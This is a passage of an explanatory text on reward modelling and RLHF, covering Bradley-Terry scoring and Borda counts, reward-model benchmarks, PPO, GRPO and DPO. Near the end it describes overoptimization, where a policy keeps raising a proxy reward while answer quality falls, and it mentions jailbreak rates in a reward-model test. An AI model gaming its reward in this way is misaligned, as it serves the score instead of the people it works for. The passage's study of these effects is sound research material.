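Later models have shown similar limits on other data. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. None reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They then also gave the models each response's length and toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The best result rose to 0.84. So a good part of what looked like unpredictable taste could be predicted from fairly crude features. But a reward model that predicts labellers' choices better by using response length isn't necessarily a better measure of quality.

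### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one score, the same for everyone, and that people choose the lower-scoring response only through random variation. This works reasonably well if people share a standard and apply it imperfectly, but less well if their standards differ.

Suppose three labellers rank responses A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can express this cycle, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which predicts an even split on every pair, as if the labellers had no preference.

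A model can represent a cycle of preferences if it reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, instead of scoring each separately. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as pairwise reward modelling. The drawback is that it doesn't give each response its own reward.

Cycles may be rare, but the Bradley-Terry model can contradict majority preferences even without one. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B to C, and the other two prefer B to C to A. A would beat either B or C three to two in a head-to-head vote. But if the training data contains every pair equally often, the model puts B first, with best-fitting scores of about 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C.

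| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B scores higher than A because of how each compares with C. All five labellers prefer B to C, while two of them prefer C to A. Each response has only one score, so B's clear win over C raises B's score, which also changes the prediction for A against B. If labellers had compared only A and B, or had compared them much more often than the other pairs, A would have come first. The choice of responses shown to labellers can therefore change which of two responses gets the higher reward, even if nobody's opinion of those two changes.

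Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this is a general pattern. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they were following. They show that with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives points for each place on a ballot. With two points for first place and one for second, the five raters give B 7 points, A 6 and C 2.

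The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any response any score. In practice, training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the reward model will follow the Borda count only approximately.

B may be a sensible compromise, since none of the five raters ranks it last and two rank A last. The problem is that the raters never agreed to a voting rule, and the developer may not know that one is in use.

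The Borda count can also fail to reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for those who need the money. Averaging each answer's value across all students would favour mentioning the grant.

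Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such an average from comparisons alone, however many it has. If the variation between people is random and has the same distribution for every response, the Borda count and the average generally produce the same order. Otherwise, they can differ even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In the five-rater example, suppose A were worth 10 to each of the three people who like it, and no other response were worth more than 2 to anyone. A would win every vote and have the highest average, but B would still get the top score. The researchers also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings could lead a system to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

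Raters can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. If the three raters who like A pretend to prefer C to B, A keeps its 6 points, C rises to 5 and B falls to 4, so A wins. Contractors who label for a wage have little reason to do this, but users whose ratings affect a product they rely on might, individually or as an organised group.

### Scores that allow for disagreement

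Siththaranjan and colleagues' own answer is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss for a pair in which labellers preferred a to b is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the role of σ. A response that everyone finds mediocre can then get a middling mean and a small s, while one that people either love or hate gets a similar mean and a large s. An ordinary reward model would give both about the same score.

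They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on the combined data, its input doesn't include which instruction the labeller was following. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

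| Reward model in Siththaranjan and colleagues' test | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, so that a response did badly if some labellers would strongly object to it. This reduced the jailbreak rate to about half that of the standard model, though accuracy fell by two points. Using the average of the predicted distribution made the jailbreak result worse. The experiment tested only reward models and didn't train a policy on these scores.

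A personalised or group-aware reward model takes the rater's identity or group as an extra input. In the five-rater example, it could learn one consistent set of scores for the three who prefer A and another for the two who prefer B. Someone still has to decide whose scores to use when everybody gets the same chatbot. The approach also needs a record of who gave each judgement, which most preference datasets lack.

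Multi-objective reward models give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe one that uses a gating layer to select the qualities that matter for the task. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes another example, ArmoRM, whose gating network sets the weights according to the prompt. Weighting by prompt would help where the disagreement is about the task, since correctness can get more weight for a medical question than for a poem request. It wouldn't help when two people want different answers to the same prompt, because the weights don't depend on who is asking. The developer can still see and change the weights, which is harder when a single score combines all the qualities.

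### How developers test reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the better one higher. Leading models soon did so well that the test could barely separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmark results now marks *RewardBench* as saturated, but not its 2025 successor, *RewardBench 2*.

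Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder than the original RewardBench by giving each prompt in most categories one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real chatbot conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, dropped from 95.0 to 76.5.

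Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is the best conventional reward model on RewardBench 2, with an average of 84.1. It was still the strongest in a May 2026 comparison by Weng, Hu and colleagues, in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their own system, which combines a language model's judgements with checks written in code, averaged 85.1. The two systems have quite different strengths despite their similar averages.

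| Category | What the test asks for | Skywork-V2 8B | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | spotting invented facts and basic errors | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise instructions | obeying rules such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Mathematics | picking the correct solution | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety | refusing or complying as appropriate | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Focus | staying on the topic of the question | 98.4 | 82.7 |
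| Ties | treating equally correct answers alike | 81.2 | 97.3 |

The ties category tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. Reward models rarely learn this from ordinary preference data, especially if the developer has dropped the ties. For the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", a reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and well above any wrong answer. If it scored "red" much higher than the other colours, it would train the policy to say "red" every time.

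Skywork's weakest category is precise instructions, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also found this weakness. A Skywork model had the highest average on three reward benchmarks, at 90.3, but scored 64.1 on precise instructions, while a judge that used written criteria scored 81.9. A program can easily check whether a response contains the letter u, but this hardly affects a general impression of quality.

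RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether a reward model can recognise a better answer when the worse one has the more impressive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1% on the hardest pairs, worse than guessing. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on Skywork's older preference data, scored 42.4%, so the larger size didn't help. A newer Skywork model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scored 93.5%. This style bias seems to depend a good deal on the training data, and developers have reduced it a lot since 2024.

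### Whether a high score predicts a better policy

A reward model's score on a good benchmark predicts how well it will choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the answer it scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The reward models' average scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

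The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, with each of 17 reward models. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies. But among those that suited the policy, the results were about equally good for any RewardBench 2 score between 49.8 and 68.5.

Some of the reward models with the best benchmark scores did badly at this. Policies improved much less when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, even a closely related one. For example, Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct derive from the same base model, but a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tülu. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues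 therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Developers may have been tuning their models to the benchmark by then. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for those the team had trained itself.

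Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 100 would leave its accuracy unchanged, but the differences that determine which responses training makes more probable would be a hundred times smaller. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and others, who found that a reward model's usefulness in training depends both on how often it puts the policy's own responses in the right order and on how widely its scores for them vary. A reward model can also be accurate on the responses in a benchmark but wrong about the unusual ones a policy produces when trained to raise its score.

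## How a score changes the model's weights

Reinforcement learning could simply push the reward model's score as high as possible. But the scores are only trustworthy for responses similar to those the labellers compared, so the usual objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π writes to it, and r is the reward model's score. The number β sets how much distance from the reference model π_ref costs. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is

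KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where the sum runs over every possible response. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the whole sum for a language model, but it equals the average of the logarithm over responses that the policy writes, so each new response provides an estimate. Training can therefore subtract the penalty response by response:

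R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Suppose the special-rocket answer to the moon-landing prompt scores 1.4, and the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the reward is about 1.4 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.1.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety, since a policy that always writes the same answer is far from the reference model. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their story experiments, where labellers judged only the tone of a continuation. When they replaced the labellers with a program that scored how positive the text was, policies that moved further from the reference model got higher scores but wrote less natural text.

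Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, the team therefore set a target distance and used a simple controller to adjust β by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far away and lowering it when the policy was too close. Most current RLHF code uses a fixed β, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

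### The policy gradient

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can follow its slope. The reward depends on the weights mainly through the tokens the policy samples, and a change from "rocket" to "programme" is discrete, so it has no slope to follow. The policy gradient instead uses the probabilities of the responses, which change smoothly with the weights.

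For one prompt, the average reward is Σ π(y) R(y). Its slope with respect to the weights, written ∇, is Σ R(y) ∇π(y). (R also depends on the weights through the penalty, but that contribution averages to zero.) Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the slope becomes

Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over the policy's own responses, so training can estimate it by having the policy write some responses, scoring them and averaging R(y) ∇log π(y). The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

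∇log π(y) = Σ ∇log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

Each term is the change in the weights that would make one token more probable. The update multiplies all of them by R.

In this form the estimate is very noisy. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every response the policy samples, including poor ones. Better responses get a bigger push and become more probable over time, but in a small batch the result depends heavily on which responses were sampled. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average reward for that prompt, reduces this noise. The difference R − b is called the advantage. If the policy's responses to the moon prompt have an average reward of 0.9, a response with a reward of 1.4 has an advantage of +0.5 and one with a reward of 0.2 has an advantage of −0.7. The update makes every token of the first response more probable and every token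 of the second less probable.

Subtracting a baseline b from the score doesn't bias the gradient estimate, as long as b doesn't depend on the response. The extra term averages to b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals b × Σ ∇π(y). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0 and the term is 0 on average.

A toy policy with three possible responses shows the effect. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the average reward is 0.7. If a softmax turns one adjustable number per response into these probabilities, the average push on each number is the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.35, +0.09 and +0.26. Adding 100 to every reward leaves these averages unchanged. But without a baseline, each sample would give a push, scaled by about 100, towards whichever response came up, and the real differences would show only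 after a huge number of samples.

Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, which is a weakness when responses are long. If the special-rocket answer is good apart from a wrong date, the update makes the wrong date more probable too. With enough samples this effect should average out, provided that wrong dates lower the score.

### Proximal policy optimization

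PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, uses a value model to give each token its own advantage. The value model is a second network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs as a copy of the reward model.

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the value model's prediction rises over six tokens from 0.45 to 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, which is the reward the response receives. The simplest way to calculate a token's advantage is to subtract the prediction at that token from the final reward, so the first token gets +0.28 and the last gets 0. Another way is to use the change from one prediction to the next, which gives +0.10 for the first step. PPO usually blends the two, a technique called generalized advantage estimation. Training adjusts the value model alongside the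 policy to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that follow.

PPO also applies the KL penalty token by token. For each token, it subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It adds the reward model's score only at the last token. The total is the same R as before, but the penalty now falls on the tokens where the policy departs from the reference model.

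The other addition is a limit on how far each batch of responses can move the policy. Developers often make several updates on the same batch. After the first one, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the responses, so PPO weights each token's advantage A by the ratio

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. The objective for each token is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

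The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once its probability passes 0.12, and beyond that point the token doesn't contribute to updates on this batch. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the probability falls below 0.08. If a token with a positive advantage has instead fallen to a probability of, say, 0.05, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still raise the probability. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

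Clipping keeps the policy close to its own version from a few updates ago, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the frozen reference model. Clipping alone would not keep the policy near its starting point, because small steps can add up to a long distance over many batches. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained on 2 million responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, which makes roughly 2,000 to 4,000 batches.

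### InstructGPT's gains and losses

After training with PPO, even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in labellers' comparisons, and the largest version won 85% of the time. The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix, which is text placed before each prompt to improve the answer. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best prefix, and the team used the one that got the highest score from the reward model. GPT-3 did better with the prefix, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3 and got nearly the same results.

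The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers point out that such collections favour tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, while more than half of their customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

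InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, which made its output worse when the instructions were bad. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about the same number when the prompt didn't mention it. When the prompt asked outright for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did.

Training with PPO also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the PPO updates, which adds a term to the objective:

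γ × average of log π(pretraining text)

The number γ sets how much this term counts. The change reduced the drops in performance on every dataset, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, although it still trailed on DROP, the second version of SQuAD and translation. Labellers' preferences hardly changed. "InstructGPT" usually refers to the version with this mixing.

Raising β holds the policy closer to a model that hasn't lost these skills, but it reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. This is probably because the KL penalty only measures drift on responses to customers' prompts, so the policy can stay close to the reference model there and still change on a French sentence or a reading test. Pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 had learned.

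### Group relative policy optimization

The value model is expensive. It is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, and it has to learn during training too. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced an algorithm that does without it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own mean reward as the baseline:

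A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model gives four answers to 17 × 24 and only the first and last are correct, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both 0.5, gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The rest of the objective is much like PPO's, including the clipped ratio.

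If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal about the task. This happens often when a question is too hard or too easy for the policy. A policy that answers correctly one time in ten will produce four answers with equal rewards about 66% of the time. With 64 answers, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

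As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If only one of 64 answers is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which brings the two advantages to 0.98 and 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a trade-off, because a rare correct answer to a hard question may be the most useful one for training the policy.

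Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise when the rewards come from a reward model. Four responses that score 1.40, 1.41, 1.39 and 1.40 are probably equally good, but GRPO gives the second an advantage of +1.41 and the third −1.41. Both are further from zero than the advantages in the arithmetic example.

*DeepSeekMath*'s formula also averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the group. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, each token of the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much, which may train the policy to write longer answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead, and another variant, DAPO, averages over all the tokens in the batch.

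GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward, which keeps it out of the advantages. With u as the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate of the KL divergence is

u − log u − 1

This estimate is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, u is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. If the probabilities are swapped, the estimate is 0.31. The plain logarithm would give 0.69 in the first case and −0.69 in the second. Both methods give the same average over tokens that the policy samples.

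In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO's rewards came from a trained reward model, though people sometimes treat GRPO as part of the pass-or-fail approach because it was later used with such checks. DeepSeek used β = 0.04. It made only one update on each batch, so the policy and π_old were identical and clipping should have had no effect.

*DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with a simpler method in which the policy repeatedly writes answers and learns to imitate the correct ones. The simpler method reinforces all correct answers equally and never penalizes wrong ones. GRPO did better on two mathematics benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which the paper attributes to GRPO varying how strongly it reinforces or penalizes each answer. However, the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because GRPO used scores from a reward model while the simpler method checked answers directly.

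### The best policy under the penalty

PPO and GRPO move the policy towards higher reward in small steps. For the KL-penalised objective, it is also possible to write down where those steps should end. For each prompt the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step of algebra. Replacing r in the objective with β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z turns the objective into

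β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when that term is zero, which happens when π equals π*.

In the three-response policy, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e² gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the new probabilities, which are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

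| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Always response 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, the best policy reaches an objective of 1.35 − 0.32, or 1.03. Always choosing the highest-scoring response gives 2.00 − 1.61, or 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 from not training. Halving β halves the penalty for a given distance from the starting model, and the best policy then puts 80% of its probability on response 3.

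A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward, so this kind of training can only reweight responses the reference model might already produce. In practice, a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies each response's unnormalized weight and Z by the same factor. The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores therefore doesn't matter here, even if it differs between prompts.

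The formula doesn't replace training, because nobody can calculate Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each passage had more than 10¹¹² possible continuations. But the formula does make it possible to train on preferences without a reward model.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula backwards. If every reward has a best policy, every policy is also the best one for some reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives that reward:

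r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The three-response example confirms this. At β = 1, the logarithms of 0.18/0.5, 0.29/0.3 and 0.53/0.2 are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

Z is still impossible to calculate, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

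loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same loss that trains a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Minimising this loss adjusts the policy directly. The paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* because that expression gives a score for any response.

Suppose a labeller prefers the special-rocket answer to the Apollo answer. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the rocket answer and halves that of the Apollo answer, with β = 1 the prediction rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same change raises the prediction to only 53%, so the policy has to move much further from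 the reference model to fit the labeller's choice. To reach a prediction of 73%, the odds between the two answers would have to shift by a factor of about 22,000. If each answer is 100 tokens long, that is a change of roughly 5% in each token's probability.

The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is weighted more heavily when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

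DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, as the table shows.

| | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models needed besides the policy | reference, reward, value | reference, and a reward model or verifier | reference |
| What each response competes with | the value model's prediction | the rest of its group | the other response in the pair |
| New responses during training | yes | yes | no |
| KL penalty | in the reward for each token | a separate term in the loss | implied by the formula |

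Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Their models had up to 6 billion parameters, so these results are only modest evidence about much larger models.

The main drawback of DPO is that it learns only from responses already in the data. A separate reward model can score new responses from the policy, including answers to prompts that no labeller has seen. With plain DPO, behaviour that emerges during training gets no feedback unless someone collects new preference pairs.

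Two experiments suggest that fresh responses help, though neither tested DPO. *DeepSeekMath* compared imitating correct answers from the initial model with imitating correct answers from the policy as it trained. The two methods did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh answers did clearly better later, as the policy became less like the initial model. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helped to keep collecting comparisons on the policy's newest responses and retraining the reward model on them. Labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time on Reddit summaries, but the fresh comparisons made no difference on cheerful story continuations.

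Developers can partly make up for this by collecting preference pairs from the current model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million such pairs. If developers use a public dataset instead, the responses may have come from a quite different model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference model.

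The KL penalty is also less direct in DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in each pair in the dataset. Both responses can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared. If a dataset contains each pair only once, the loss has no target for the size of the gap, so the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference model. Similar pairs with conflicting labels limit this movement, as does stopping training early.

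### Algorithms in recent recipes

No single algorithm has replaced PPO. Developers of the most capable models, including ChatGPT and Claude, don't publish full training details, so most of the evidence comes from open models. DeepSeek used GRPO for DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024 and for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* still includes the KL penalty.

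DeepSeek trained R1 by alternating between supervised and reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, then ran a long stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It then built a new supervised dataset of about 800,000 examples, mostly from the resulting model's best responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning combined correctness checks with reward models trained on preferences. The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family followed a similar plan.

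By 2026, several developers were training specialist models separately and then combining them. A developer starts with one model, makes a copy for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and trains each copy with more supervised fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning. A final student model then writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for the tokens in them, a step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

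Developers have also changed the clipping to suit large models. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and their token-by-token ratios can be unstable. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, instead uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Clipping can also hold back rare but useful tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, its ratio is 2, which is far outside the usual range, so clipping stops that batch from raising the probability further even though the token is still very unlikely. CISPO, another variant, caps the ratio used to weight each token but still lets every token contribute to the update.

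The KL penalty has become less common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers turn it off entirely with the shift towards verifiable rewards. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (May 2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the penalty from its objective. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) includes it in its definition of GRPO but allows β to be zero.

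A likely reason for dropping the penalty is that a check on a final answer stays about as accurate however far the policy drifts, which isn't true of a reward model. Dropping it also saves memory, because training no longer needs the reference model. The penalty may not have restricted these policies much. According to the formula for the best policy, which ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04 means that a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds of the better response by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Training stops long before the policy reaches that point, so a penalty this small probably does more to slow the policy's drift than to determine where it ends up.

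## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model scores answers in place of human judges, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to do whatever raises the score. At first the answers usually improve as the score rises. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving, and the answers may eventually get worse. Training past the point where the answers stop improving is called overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

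One cause is too little preference data. The reward model's scores then contain random error, and choosing the highest-scoring response partly means choosing the luckiest error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution, then on average

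gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When answer quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. A higher score still indicates a better answer.

The score can also rise while quality falls because the policy starts to write responses unlike any the labellers compared. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better and give its highest score to a 3,000-word explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old.

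The labellers may also have been wrong. If they preferred a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also score the false answer higher. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error, and including unfamiliar responses among them corrects the reward model on those responses, but neither corrects a mistake that most labellers share.

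### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization takes many judgements, because people have to keep reassessing the policy as it changes. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

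They optimised with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning using PPO. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights unchanged and optimises more strongly as the number of candidates, n, grows.

One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

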